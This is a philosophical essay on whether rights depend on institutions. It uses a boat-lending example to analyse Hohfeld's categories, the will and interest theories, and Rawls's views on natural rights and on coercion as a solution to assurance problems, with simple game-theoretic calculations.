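# Whether Rights Depend on Courts, Police and Armies

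## Kinds of rights and what institutions might do for them

A right is an entitlement to do something, or to have other people do or not do something. Lawyers deal mostly with rights that statutes, contracts and court decisions confer. Philosophers, and most people when they complain of injustice, also speak of rights that no government has granted, such as a slave's right to freedom where the law treats slaves as property. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether such rights exist. Some hold that a right exists only where institutions can enforce it. Others hold that people have rights before any law or state, and that courts, police and armies only protect them. Readers often cite the American political philosopher John Rawls for the first view, though his texts lend support to both.

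A small case keeps the dispute concrete. Ada owns a rowing boat. Ben asks to borrow it until Sunday and promises to bring it back, and Ada agrees. Sunday passes and Ben keeps the boat. Does Ada have a right to it? Imagine the same events in four settings:

- an empty shore, where Ada and Ben are the only people;
- a village with a custom that borrowers return things on the agreed day, but with nobody whose job it is to judge disputes;
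- a village with the same custom and an elder who hears disputes and announces who is in the right, but who cannot make anyone obey;
- a state with courts and police.

Ben does the same thing in all four cases, but what Ada can do about it differs. People disagree about whether this difference affects the right itself or only her chances of getting the boat back.

### Four things "a right" can mean

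The word "right" causes part of the trouble. Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist, noticed that lawyers used it for four different relations between people and switched between them in the middle of an argument. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), but use "liberty" for what Hohfeld called "privilege".

| Relation | Definition | In the boat case | What the other party has |
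|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it | Ada's claim that Ben return the boat on Sunday | A duty |
| Liberty | A has a liberty to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it | Ben's freedom to row the boat until Sunday | No claim that A refrain |
| Power | A has a power if and only if A can change her own or someone else's claims, liberties, powers or immunities | Ada's ability to lend the boat, sell it, or tell Ben to keep it | A liability: exposure to the change |
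| Immunity | A has an immunity if and only if B cannot make such a change to A's position | Ada's protection against Ben making himself the owner by announcing it | A disability: inability to make the change |

Owning the boat involves all four kinds of right. Ada and Ben each exercised a power when they arranged the loan. Ada gave Ben a liberty to use the boat by lending it to him, and Ben gave Ada a claim to its return by promising to bring it back.

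The dispute about institutions is mainly about claims, or claim-rights. A claim-right is a right that another party do or not do something, and that party owes the holder a matching duty. Breaking such a duty wrongs the holder, as Ben wrongs Ada, whereas a rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, uses this as a test: if breaking the duty would wrong a particular person, then talk of that person's "right" refers to a claim-right.

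People who don't distinguish the four kinds of rights can easily talk past one another about life without government. In the state of nature that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century, everyone has unlimited liberties of self-defence and nobody has a claim against attack. On Hobbes's version of the empty shore, Ada may row off with the boat at night, and Ben may stop her. She has a liberty to take the boat but no claim-right to it. A philosopher who says that there are rights in the state of nature therefore tells us little without specifying which kind.

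In Hohfeld's scheme, Ada would have no claim against Ben if he could cancel it simply by keeping the boat, because keeping the boat is exactly what the claim forbids. Kramer's *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* makes this point with the example of a claim against being punched that vanishes when the puncher swings his arm. So Ben's keeping the boat cannot by itself deprive Ada of her right. If she has no right on the empty shore, there must be another reason, such as the absence of anyone to acknowledge or enforce it.

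### Where a right comes from

Philosophers also sort rights by their source. A legal right comes from the rules of an actual legal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, the law can create one in two main ways. A rule or court decision can confer it directly, or the law can treat something people do, such as making a contract, as enough to create it. In the state, Ada's loan would normally give her a right in the second way. A customary right exists by local convention, and Ada has one in both villages. A moral right rests on moral reasons, whether or not any law contains it. Here the obvious reason is that Ben gave his word and Ada relied on it when she lent the boat.

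Legal and moral rights can differ. SMU's *Understanding Rights in a Moral Context* gives the example of the American South before the Civil War, where slaveholders had legal but not moral property rights in their slaves, while the slaves had moral rights to liberty and equality. Anyone who accepts that description accepts that a moral right can exist even when the local courts and police oppose it. Someone who ties all rights to institutions has to describe the case differently, perhaps by saying that the slaves ought to have had rights.

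Natural rights are a subclass of moral rights, and writers define them in two ways. Some define them as the moral rights that human beings have because of their nature. Others define them as moral rights that exist independently of any law, enforcement, convention or social recognition. Ada's claim might meet the second definition without meeting the first. It came from a promise about a boat, so she hardly has it because of her nature, but Ben might owe her the boat even if there were no law, custom or onlooker. The second, wider definition is more useful here because the question is what rights need from institutions.

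### Control or interest

Hohfeld's scheme does not explain why Ben owes his duty to Ada rather than to her sister, who was hoping to go fishing on Monday. Two competing theories offer an explanation.

On the will theory, a right is control over another person's duty. As Kramer, an opponent of the theory, states it, someone holds a claim-right exactly when she is competent and authorised to control whether the matching duty exists and whether anyone enforces it. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, divided this control into three stages. Ada, unlike her sister, has control at all three. Before any breach, she can keep Ben's duty in force or cancel it by telling him the boat is his. After a breach, she can pursue him or let the matter drop. After a judgment in her favour, she can insist on the remedy or waive it.

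On the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to the holder's life. In Joseph Raz's version, the most cited, a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. Ada's interest in having her boat back, or in being able to rely on what people promise her, would be the reason for Ben's duty. In Kramer's weaker version, the interest need not justify the duty, so long as the duty by its nature protects something typically good for a being like the holder, and the holder is the kind of being that can have claim-rights.

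Neither theory fits everything that people call a right. The will theory cannot account for a right that its holder has no power to give up, such as the right not to be enslaved. The interest theory is both too narrow and too broad, as two of Valentini's examples show. She still owns an ugly ornament that she put at the bottom of a closet years ago and forgot, though her interest in it is far too slight to give anyone else a strong duty. An elderly woman struggling to cross the street has an interest weighty enough to give a passer-by a duty to help, yet most people would deny that she has a claim-right to that help of the kind a baker has to the price of his bread.

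The choice between the theories decides who can hold rights. Suppose the boat belongs to a three-year-old who inherited it. An interest theorist can say that Ben wrongs the child. A will theorist has to say that the right belongs to her guardian, who can sue or forgive, and that the child merely benefits. The same goes for animals and for adults with severe mental disabilities. Graham (2010), in *Rights*, notes that a will theorist can still accept duties towards animals and foetuses, but not rights that correspond to those duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights lists AI networks, rivers and the dead among the disputed right-holders. On the will theory, an artificial system would need the ability and the authority to make choices about other people's duties. On the interest theory, things would have to be able to go better or worse for it, and many interest theorists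 add that its well-being must matter for its own sake.

A will theorist can believe in rights without courts. Someone with no court to go to seems to have little control over anything, but will theorists disagree about how much control a right needs. Wayne Sumner, for example, counts only one power as indispensable, the power to extinguish the right and the matching duty, and he points out that this power needs no institutions. Ada has it on the empty shore, because she can tell Ben to keep the boat.

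### Three senses of "enforceable"

Ada's right can be enforceable in three senses. It is morally enforceable if someone may rightly use force to secure it. Perhaps Ada may pull the boat out of Ben's hands even on the empty shore. It is legally enforceable if someone has a legal power to secure it. Frydrych (2015), in *The Architecture of Rights*, lists the usual powers, which include demanding performance, starting a lawsuit, resorting to self-help and having a court order carried out. Ada has these powers only in the state. Her right is enforceable in practice if someone is likely to secure it. In a village where everybody borrows from everybody, Ben may well return the boat within the week because his neighbours have stopped speaking to him. In the state, Ada may win her case but find that Ben has sold the boat and left the country.

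So a right can be enforceable in one sense and not in another, and this also happens within legal systems. Courts will not enforce certain contracts, and they turn away claims that come too late. If Ada waits too many years to sue, she may have what lawyers call an imperfect right, one that the law acknowledges but will not enforce. Frydrych accepts that even a wholly unenforceable legal right is still a right, though a defective one. He attributes the defect less to the lack of force than to the lack of any way to get a binding ruling on whether the right exists or how far it reaches. Without such a ruling, the holder and the person under the duty may not know what is owed.

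Kramer separates a duty from anything officials do about it. The duty makes it wrong for Ben to keep the boat but doesn't stop him from keeping it, and even well-run legal systems mostly act after the breach, by imposing sanctions. This leaves open whether a duty can exist without any such system in the background.

### Four roles for institutions

What would Ada gain from an institution? There are four quite different things it might do for her.

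An institution might create the right. Before there was a custom of lending or a law of property, perhaps Ada did not own the boat, even if she usually used it.

An institution might settle what a right requires. Suppose Ben owes Ada a boat, and a storm cracked its hull on Saturday. They could honestly disagree about whether he owes her a repaired boat, the cracked one, or its price. On a shore with no institutions, neither has the authority to decide for the other.

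An institution might also assure people that others will respect the right. Ada lends her boat more readily if she expects to get it back. Ben may be willing to return what he borrows, but refuse if he suspects that everyone else keeps what they can get. This is the assurance problem, in which people willing to cooperate may refuse because they doubt that others will.

Finally, it might enforce the right after a breach, by taking the boat from Ben or making him pay.

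"Rights require institutions" can therefore mean four things. If it means that institutions create rights, Ben owes Ada nothing on the empty shore. If it means that they settle the content of rights, he may owe her something, but it can be unclear what he owes, or nobody has the standing to decide. If it means that they assure people that others will respect their rights, Ben's duty may be clear, but Ada would be foolish to count on it, and some would add that he cannot fairly be asked to act alone. If it means that they enforce rights after a breach, Ada's right may be real and clear but still of little use to her. Only the first claim denies that she has a right. An argument for any of the others needs a further premise to reach that conclusion, such as that a right nobody can enforce is no right.

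Rights differ in how much they depend on institutions to settle who must do what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill with the point that, without institutions, a right to health care leaves open who must provide it and what they must do. A right not to be assaulted leaves neither open, since everyone must refrain from assault. Ada's claim to the boat is more like the right not to be assaulted, because Ben knows that he made a promise and what he promised. Someone could accept that people have no right to health care until institutions exist, but deny that the same is true of Ada's right to the boat.

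Courts, police and armies do not divide these roles neatly among themselves. A court supplies authoritative judgment by deciding who owes what in a way that binds both sides. The police supply compulsion inside a society, and also some assurance beforehand, because people know they might turn up. An army supplies defence against outsiders. The village elder is something like a court without police. She can say that Ben owes Ada the boat and the price of a new oar, but whether Ada gets them depends on Ben and the neighbours. Their quarrel doesn't call for an army, as a raid from across the water that took every boat in the village might. Even a good argument for courts is therefore not enough to show that armies are needed too.

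In the state, Ada has a claim against Ben for the boat, and she may also have a claim against the state for help in getting it. The two claims are easy to confuse. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein have argued that citizens' rights to state enforcement are all positive, meaning that they are rights to be given something. That seems correct about Ada's claim against the state, because somebody has to pay the judges and the police, but it does not follow that her claim against Ben depends on anyone paying them.

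There are four main positions on whether Ada has a right to the boat. On the enforcement view, a right exists only if there is a working means of enforcing it, so Ada has none on the empty shore if nothing there can make Ben return the boat. On the recognition view, rights need a social norm or practice that acknowledges them but not a state, so the village custom is enough. On the Kantian view, named after Immanuel Kant, rights are real but provisional without a public authority and become conclusive only under one. On the natural-rights view, some rights exist before and apart from all institutions, and Ben may owe Ada her boat even if nobody else ever hears of it.

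## What Rawls says about the source of rights

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls looks for principles to govern a society's "basic structure", meaning its major institutions working as one scheme of cooperation. He asks which principles people would agree to if nobody knew their own social position, talents or convictions. He argues that people in this imagined situation, which he calls the original position, would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that everyone can have at once. The second sets conditions on inequalities of wealth and office. Since his subject is institutions, most of what he writes about rights concerns the rights that institutions ought to give people. His remarks on where rights come from are scattered across the book and suggest two different answers.

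### Rights that institutions define

In §10 Rawls defines an institution as "a public system of rules" that defines offices and positions, with their rights, duties, powers and immunities. The rules permit some actions and forbid others, and they provide for penalties and defences when someone breaks them. His examples are games and rituals, trials and parliaments, markets and systems of property. An institution exists at a given time and place when people regularly do what its rules specify, on the public understanding that everyone is to follow them.

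This definition covers much more than courts and police forces. The village custom about borrowed things would meet it even without an elder, as long as the villagers follow the custom and know that the others know it too. The neighbours' refusal to speak to Ben could count as the penalty. So when Rawls writes that institutions define rights, he is not yet saying that rights depend on courts, let alone armies.

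In an early article, *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) used the word "practice" for any activity structured by a system of rules that defines offices, roles, moves, penalties and defences. He argued that practices come before the particular cases that fall under them. Nobody can castle without the rules of chess, however they move the pieces, and nobody can vote without rules for voting. Some rights are like this, and only an institution can create them.

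Rawls brings courts and officials into the article when he defines punishment. On his definition, a person is punished when the recognised authorities of a state take away some of his normal rights as a citizen because he has broken a law. The law must have been on the books before the offence, and a trial by due process must have established that he broke it. A mob that locks a thief in a cellar harms him but does not punish him in this sense. The definition doesn't show that rights also depend on courts, because it covers how officials take away a citizen's normal rights, not how he came to have them.

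Rawls's article "Two Concepts of Rules" is also poor evidence of what he came to think gives people their basic rights, because in it he was defending utilitarianism. He argued that good consequences justify whole institutions, while judges just apply the rules. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would have to let officials frame an innocent man if hanging him deterred enough crime. Rawls imagined an institution for doing this, called it "telishment", and replied that it would be too dangerous to set up, since nobody could keep a check on the officials or know whether a convict was guilty. On this argument, the innocent man's protection depends on which rules work best for society. Rawls later gave up that way of defending rights, and in a preface to *A Theory of Justice* dated 1990 he wrote that he did not believe utilitarianism could account satisfactorily for the basic rights of free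 and equal citizens. He did keep the article's account of how rules create moves and offices in that book.

Rawls's passages on liberty come closest to the enforcement view, and someone who read only these passages might well conclude that nobody has rights without a coercive legal order. In §11 he writes that the public rules of the basic structure define the liberties in his first principle, and he calls liberty "a certain pattern of social forms". In §38 he describes liberty as "a complex of rights and duties defined by institutions". He also defines a legal system there as "a coercive order of public rules", addressed to rational persons, that regulates their conduct and gives them a framework for cooperation. Clubs have public rules too, but a legal system covers far more of life, has final authority over a territory, and generally reserves the more extreme forms of coercion for its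 own agencies.

That conclusion overlooks §32, where Rawls explains any liberty by saying who is free, what constraint they are free from, and what they are free to do. The constraints can include public opinion and social pressure as well as law. Rawls then says he will mostly discuss constitutional and legal restrictions, and that "in these cases" liberty is a structure of institutions. When he repeats the definition in §38, he adds "as I have said", referring back to §32. He is defining liberty under law, so legal rules naturally define it.

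Even liberty under law depends only partly on enforcement. Rawls says people have freedom of conscience when the law neither requires nor forbids any religious practice and others have a legal duty not to interfere. Someone too poor or ignorant to use a liberty still has it, though it is worth less to him. But Rawls expects the law to protect people from interference, and he holds that an institution exists only where people regularly act on its rules. If the police arrest every critic, citizens do not have free speech, even if the constitution guarantees it. Legal liberties therefore require people to follow the rules most of the time, but they do not require a remedy for every breach.

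### Duties and claims that hold without institutions

In §19 Rawls separates obligations from natural duties. People take on obligations through voluntary acts such as marrying, accepting a public office or making a promise, while natural duties bind them whatever they have chosen. His examples of natural duties are to help someone in need or danger when one can do so without excessive risk or loss, not to harm or injure others, and not to cause unnecessary suffering. These duties have "no necessary connection with institutions or social practices", and they hold between people whether or not they share institutions. He remarks that a promise not to kill someone is normally ludicrous, because the duty already exists.

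Rawls's §19 is about duties, and a duty need not give anyone a right. However, Rawls adds that people owe natural duties to "persons generally" as well as to fellow members of some arrangement, and Hohfeld pairs every duty owed to someone with a claim. On the empty shore, then, Ada seems to have a claim-right that Ben not injure her, though Rawls doesn't draw this conclusion himself. The inference from duty to right is safer for the duty not to injure than for the duty to help, which may not come with a right, as Valentini's case of the woman crossing the street suggested.

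Ada's claim to the boat is harder to classify because it depends on ownership and a promise. Rawls counts systems of property as institutions, and he holds that the obligation to keep a promise arises when someone takes advantage of a just practice. Without a practice of promising, no promise could make Ben owe Ada the boat. The practice may still exist between them if both grew up with it and know what a promise commits them to, since §10 sets no minimum number of participants. Either way, Ben's obligation would require a shared practice but not a court.

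Rawls also recognises a natural duty of justice. It requires people to support just institutions that apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements where none exist yet, at least when this doesn't cost them too much. A duty to establish just institutions requires a standard of justice that exists before they do. In Rawls's theory the original position supplies that standard, but the agreement is hypothetical, so people cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that they never agreed to anything. Once we have the principles, Rawls writes, we can forget about the original position and apply them.

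Rawls's fullest statement that some claims do not depend on institutions is in §77, which discusses the basis of equality. He says there that the beings people must treat according to the principles of justice are "moral persons", who have two capacities that he later called the two moral powers. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, which a person expresses in a plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to apply the principles of justice and act on them, at least to a minimum degree. Infants have not yet developed these capacities but get full protection because they have the potential to do so. Differences above the minimum do not matter, so a judge with an unusually fine sense of justice has the same basic rights as anyone else. Rawls compares this to points inside a circle, which have different coordinates but are all equally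 inside it.

Rawls holds that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice and leaves aside whether it is also necessary. He thinks the question has little practical importance among human beings, because the overwhelming majority have the capacity for moral personality, no race or recognised group lacks it, and withholding justice from the exceptions would put just institutions at risk. The question matters more for animals, and for any artificial agent that had only one of the two capacities that make up moral personality. Some of his other remarks in §77 suggest that moral personality is necessary. He writes that the only decisive contingency is whether someone has the capacity for a sense of justice, and that we do not seem required to give "strict justice" to creatures without it, though we have duties of compassion and humanity towards animals.

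In note 30, Rawls uses the sufficient condition to interpret the idea of natural rights. He writes that the claims justice protects depend solely on natural attributes that people can detect by ordinary reasoning, and that these attributes and the claims based on them hold "independently from social conventions and legal norms". He contrasts the rights that a theory of justice identifies with those that law and custom define. He adds that natural rights have a special weight, so a claim that other values easily override is not a natural right. Justice as fairness, his own theory, therefore has "the characteristic marks of a natural rights theory".

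This footnote is hard to reconcile with the view that Rawls ties all rights to institutions. The main text agrees with it, since Rawls writes there that the essential point is that moral personality suffices to make one "a subject of claims". However, he hardly argues for this. He admits that none of it is "literally argument" and calls it the natural completion of his theory. §77 is therefore unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that being able to give justice entitles anyone to receive it.

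Rawls also does not think that every important right is natural. In the 1990 preface, he includes a right to personal property in his theory because citizens need it for their independence and integrity. But he denies that there is a natural right to private ownership of the means of production, or a natural right of workers to own and manage their firms. He leaves those questions to each country's history, traditions and social forces.

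### Human rights and armed defence

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) moved from the single society to the principles that should govern relations between societies. His short list of human rights includes the right to life, with the means of subsistence and security; to freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; to enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; to personal property; and to have like cases treated alike. The list does not include a right to take part in government, because he allows that a "benevolent absolutism" can honour human rights while giving its people no meaningful role in political decisions.

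Rawls writes that these rights bind every society, including outlaw states, "whether or not they are supported locally". An outlaw state refuses to comply with a reasonable law of peoples, for instance by going to war for its own advantage or by violating the human rights of a minority. So if a state enslaves a minority by statute, the minority still has a right to freedom, even if every court and police officer in the country is against them. Other peoples may condemn an outlaw state, and in grave cases may impose sanctions or intervene by force. A defender of the enforcement view might answer that foreign armies supply the missing enforcement. But the violation of the right is what justifies the intervention, so the right has to exist before anyone intervenes. The rights also bind in cases that are not grave enough for Rawls to allow force.

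In both books, Rawls holds that some rights stand against local law, but *The Law of Peoples* gives different grounds for them and doesn't simply apply §77 of *A Theory of Justice* to the whole world. Rawls declines to rest human rights on people's moral and intellectual powers, because many acceptable non-liberal societies might reject such a doctrine as distinctively Western. He treats human rights as necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation. A regime that regularly violates them rules its subjects by force, as in a slave system.

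Rawls's account is less helpful on what rights people have where there is no government. Human rights, as he uses the term, limit the reasons for going to war and how a regime may treat its people, and both limits presuppose governments. The right to have like cases treated alike presupposes that someone is deciding cases. Rawls does treat some rights as more dependent on institutions than others. In a note on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, he separates rights such as security of person and freedom from torture from those that appear to presuppose specific kinds of institutions, such as social security and equal pay for equal work.

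In the book, courts are part of what makes a non-liberal society "decent", and so worthy of toleration. Its judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law follows an idea of the common good, and they must be willing to defend the society's orders publicly in court. Rawls adds that laws backed only by force are grounds for rebellion and resistance, so police alone could not give a law a claim to obedience.

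Rawls explains the right to use an army by appeal to other rights, rather than deriving rights from armies. He holds that no state may go to war merely to advance its interests, but that any society that is not aggressive and honours human rights, including a benevolent absolutism, has a right of self-defence. A liberal society that defends itself is protecting its citizens' basic freedoms and its democratic institutions, and it may conscript citizens only for the sake of liberty. An army may be the only thing that stops an invader from taking those freedoms away, but they exist before the army defends them, and honouring human rights is part of what entitles a society to fight.

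### Whether the two strands conflict

One reading reconciles most of these passages: justice determines which rights people ought to have, and institutions specify and secure them. The wording of Rawls's first principle supports this reading. He writes of an equal right to a scheme of liberties, and the rules of the scheme define the liberties. The right to an equal scheme must have a different source, because otherwise a society whose rules gave slaves no liberties would deny them nothing they had a right to. Rawls rejects that conclusion. In §10 he observes that a slave society would be unjust even if officials administered it evenly and consistently, and by the test in §77 the slaves are moral persons with a claim to equal justice. The institutional definition of liberty correctly implies that the slaves are unfree because of the institutions they live under, but they still have a claim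 to be free.

On this reading, institutions still have to work out the details of people's rights. Rawls doubts that anyone can fully specify the basic liberties apart from a society's social, economic and technological circumstances. Free speech needs rules of order for debate to be possible, and it may sometimes have to yield to the right to a fair trial. He imagines a constitutional convention, then a legislature, then judges and administrators settling such details, each with more information about their society than the last, and he accepts that several constitutions might be equally just. People have a claim to some fair and equal scheme of liberties before any of this happens, but not yet to one particular set of legal rights.

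It is also unclear who would have to meet that claim if there were no institutions. Rawls's two principles apply to the basic structure of a society, and Ada and Ben have no such structure on the empty shore. Ada can hold Ben to his natural duties, and if more people landed, she could expect him to help set up fair arrangements at reasonable cost to himself. It is hard to see what else her claim to equal liberty would involve there. Critics can fairly say that §77 gives people a claim to just institutions more than a list of ready-made rights. That is less than many natural-rights theorists want, but people have this claim without a legislature or court granting it.

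In Rawls's view, some rights need no institutions or social practices, and others need rules or practices that may not involve courts, police or armies. A right to vote needs rules of voting, and a promissory right needs a practice of promising, which a village can have without a court. Citizens' basic liberties need a constitution and laws to make them definite, and courts to apply those laws evenly. Ada's claim that Ben not injure her needs none of these. Rawls argues in §38 that even a just society will need coercive penalties, because people who doubt one another may stop cooperating. That could be true whether or not they already have rights.

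## Rawls's argument for coercive institutions

In §38 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls his argument for penalties "Hobbes's thesis". He borrows only Hobbes's reasoning about trust, not his more drastic conclusions about life without a sovereign, and applies it to a society whose members are already willing to act justly.

### Hobbes's thesis

Citizens in this society share a sense of justice, and each knows that the others want to keep to the existing arrangements, but they may still lack full confidence in one another. If Ada suspects that some people aren't doing their part, she may be tempted not to do hers. When everybody knows that the others feel this temptation too, each has more reason to doubt them, and the arrangements can collapse even though nobody wants them to.

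The doubts grow when nobody has the authority to interpret the rules because, as Rawls points out, excuses for breaking them are then particularly easy to find. Suppose Ben decides that the storm damage to Ada's boat releases him from his promise. His neighbours can't tell whether he honestly believes this or just wants a reason to keep the boat, so they will hesitate to lend him anything. A judge's ruling would stop him from using the damage as an excuse.

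Rawls gives the example of income tax, which he finds hard to imagine succeeding on a voluntary basis, even under reasonably ideal conditions. A taxpayer may be glad to pay her share and still wonder whether her neighbours are declaring everything they earn. If the government publicly penalises evasion, she has less reason to worry about this. The penalties work by changing what people expect of one another, so they need not be severe, and courts may never have to impose them. For this reason alone, Rawls concludes, "a coercive sovereign is presumably always necessary".

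Rawls then sets a limit on coercion. Citizens pay for the agency that enforces the rules, and it may wrongly interfere with their freedom. Setting it up is rational only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of liberty that instability would cause. He therefore wants penalties to be announced in advance and applied only to conduct people can avoid, so that anyone who obeys the law can feel safe. A police force that arrested people at random would fail this test even if crime fell.

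Rawls allows exceptions in extreme situations. He imagines a country where rival religious sects are collecting weapons for a civil war. The government bans firearms and convicts anyone whose house contains one, unless the householder can show that somebody else put it there. Some people may go to prison for weapons they knew nothing about. Citizens might still accept the law, provided the penalties are not too severe, because the armed sects threaten their liberty more than the law does.

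The citizens in Rawls's argument already have duties and obligations, which they suspect one another of neglecting, so penalties don't create anyone's rights. Rawls's sovereign plays three of the four roles that institutions might play. It settles what the rules require, assures people that others will comply, and enforces the rules if they don't.

### Isolation and assurance

In §42 Rawls returns to the subject by discussing public goods, which everyone in a group has to enjoy in the same amount if anyone enjoys them at all. His standard example is defence against foreign attack. An army protects a citizen whether or not she pays her taxes, and in a large country her payment makes no noticeable difference to how well it protects her, so she is tempted to let others pay. Rawls concludes that the state must arrange for such goods and enforce a rule that everyone pays.

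Following the economist Amartya Sen, Rawls distinguishes two problems. The first, the isolation problem, arises when people who decide separately all end up worse off than they could have been, although each decided rationally given what the others did. The general case is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor questions two prisoners in separate rooms. If neither confesses, each serves one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences both confess and serve five years instead of one. To solve an isolation problem, people have to identify a collective undertaking that would be better for everyone.

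Even after people agree on an arrangement, the assurance problem remains, because each still needs some sign that the others will contribute. Rawls thinks it is superficial to explain government solely by selfishness and injustice, because just people would face this problem too. He adds that people "in a large community" can't be expected to trust one another enough to make enforcement unnecessary, which leaves open the possibility that small communities could manage without it.

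### The assurance problem in numbers

Suppose Ben has Ada's boat and Ada has borrowed Ben's fishing net. On Sunday each must decide whether to return the other's property, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ben's payoff first and Ada's second. The figures stand for everything that matters to them, including fairness. Each would rather deal fairly with a fair partner than cheat them.

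| | Ada returns the net | Ada keeps the net |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben returns the boat** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ben keeps the boat** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be Ben's estimate of the chance that Ada will return the net. On average, returning the boat is worth 4*p* to him, and keeping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. He does at least as well by returning it when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

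If Ben puts the chance at 60 per cent, returning the boat is worth 2.4 and keeping it is worth 2.6, so he keeps it. Ada may reason the same way about the net. Both then get 2, although neither is a cheat and both would have preferred to return everything and get 4.

Now add an expected penalty *F* for keeping the other's property. This is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a fine of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives *F* = 1. Keeping the boat is now worth 2 + *p* − *F*, and Ben returns it when

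*p* ≥ (2 − *F*) / 3.

With no penalty, Ben needs to be two-thirds sure that Ada will return the net. With *F* = 1 he needs to be only one-third sure, and with *F* = 2 he can return the boat however little he trusts her. If he puts the chance at 60 per cent, he would return the boat at *F* = 1 but not without a penalty. If Ada then returns the net, nobody is fined, so the penalty can change what Ben does even if no court ever imposes it. Ben also knows that Ada faces the same penalty, which gives him reason to trust her more.

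The same figures show how cooperation can unravel. Suppose people in a village lend to a different neighbour each month and judge their chances of getting things back by how many borrowers returned them the month before. If 70 per cent did, everyone has reason to return what they borrow. If only 60 per cent did, everyone has reason to keep it, and the custom collapses. An expected penalty of 1 lowers the tipping point from two-thirds to one-third, so the custom could survive a much worse month.

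Game theorists call this an assurance game. The philosopher Aaron James discusses it in a chapter of Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013), using Rousseau's example of two hunters. They eat best if they hunt a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag by himself gets nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable, since neither hunter gains by changing his plan alone. When the hunters are unsure of each other, the hare is the safer choice. The boat game has the same structure. If Ben has no idea what Ada will do and treats her two choices as equally likely, he does better to keep the boat unless the expected penalty is at least 0.5.

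The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if someone who keeps the other's property while getting his own back receives 5 instead of 3. Keeping the boat is then worth 2 + 3*p* to Ben, which is more than the 4*p* he gets from returning it, whatever the value of *p*. Even if he were certain that Ada would return the net, he would get 5 by keeping the boat and only 4 by returning it. Trust is therefore not enough, and Ben returns the boat only if he faces a penalty of at least 1 for keeping it.

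In a footnote, Rawls says that two prisoners would escape their dilemma if it were shared knowledge between them that both accepted the principles of justice. This is consistent with the result about trust because people with a sense of justice value the outcomes differently. A fair-minded prisoner would not count his freedom as a gain if his partner had to serve ten years for it. This sense of justice turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and the shared knowledge then lets the prisoners trust each other. Rawls calls Hobbes's state of nature the classical case of a prisoner's dilemma, whereas James models it as an assurance game, in which people who would all prefer peace may fail to get it because none of them can safely go first.

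### From sanctions to a state

In the formula, *F* can come from any source, such as a fine, the loss of Ben's good name, or the neighbours' refusal to lend him anything next season. If being left out of the lending leaves him worse off by 1 on average, he needs no more trust in Ada than he would if a court fined him 1. The model therefore supports having some sanction. To conclude that a state must impose it, Rawls needs further premises about why other sanctions would be too weak or too unfair.

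Rawls himself supplies the premise that scale matters. In a village, a dozen people may soon know what Ben did, but in a country of millions, nobody can keep track of who contributed to the army, and one person's failure to pay does no visible harm that would anger the neighbours.

Anonymity weakens informal sanctions in a similar way. Suppose Ben would lose 4 from a bad reputation. If the people he deals with have a one-in-two chance of hearing about the boat, *F* is 2 and he returns it. In a city where the chance is one in twenty, *F* is only 0.2, and he needs to be 60 per cent sure of Ada before he returns it. A court with records and a police force can find people whom gossip would never reach, but a guild that kept a public list of defaulters might too.

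Impartiality matters because sanctions can punish the wrong person. The neighbours may side with Ada because she is their cousin, and shun Ben even though he returned the boat. If *G* is the expected penalty for someone who complies, Ben returns the boat when *p* ≥ (2 − *F* + *G*) / 3. With *F* and *G* both at 1, he again needs two-thirds confidence, as if there were no sanction. This gives Rawls a reason to want fair trials that is independent of how harsh the penalties are. It also counts against a state whose courts can be bribed.

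These premises make a good case for public courts and enforcement in a large society of strangers. They are weaker support for the claim that one body must hold all the force, since several bodies might divide the work. They also support an army only indirectly. Rawls assumes that people need defence and uses it as an example of a good they will not reliably pay for without enforcement, so his argument explains why they need tax collectors.

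Institutions can also build confidence without raising *F*. According to *The Stability of Institutions*, an article on Rousseau and Rawls, Rawls describes two ways to make institutions last. One is to persuade people who reject them and, if necessary, coerce them, as in Hobbes. The other is for institutions to foster a sense of justice in citizens, who then defend them. In the boat game, the second method would raise *p*, because people who have grown up under fair arrangements have more reason to expect fairness from each other.

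Whether a lack of assurance excuses anyone is a further question. Rawls writes that the sense of justice leads people to do their share when they believe enough others will do theirs. This is plausible for a sea wall that is useless unless most of the village helps build it. James gives the example of someone who could spend all her spare money on cutting her own greenhouse emissions. If others carry on as before, her sacrifice achieves little, and the money might have helped a poor person down the street. Even if she and everyone else have the best of motives, they may lack a common scheme that would make their combined efforts effective.

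James sets aside acts that are wrong whatever other people are doing, such as needless murder. Injuring Ada would be one of these. Ben's duty to return her boat is closer to these cases than to the sea wall, because returning it benefits her even if every other borrower in the village keeps what they borrowed. Both duties hold even if the villagers are failing to cooperate on something else. Even when Ben may take precautions, James thinks he needs evidence about the particular person he is dealing with. To justify breaking an appointment with Ada, Ben would need grounds for thinking that she won't turn up, and the fact that people in general break their promises isn't enough.

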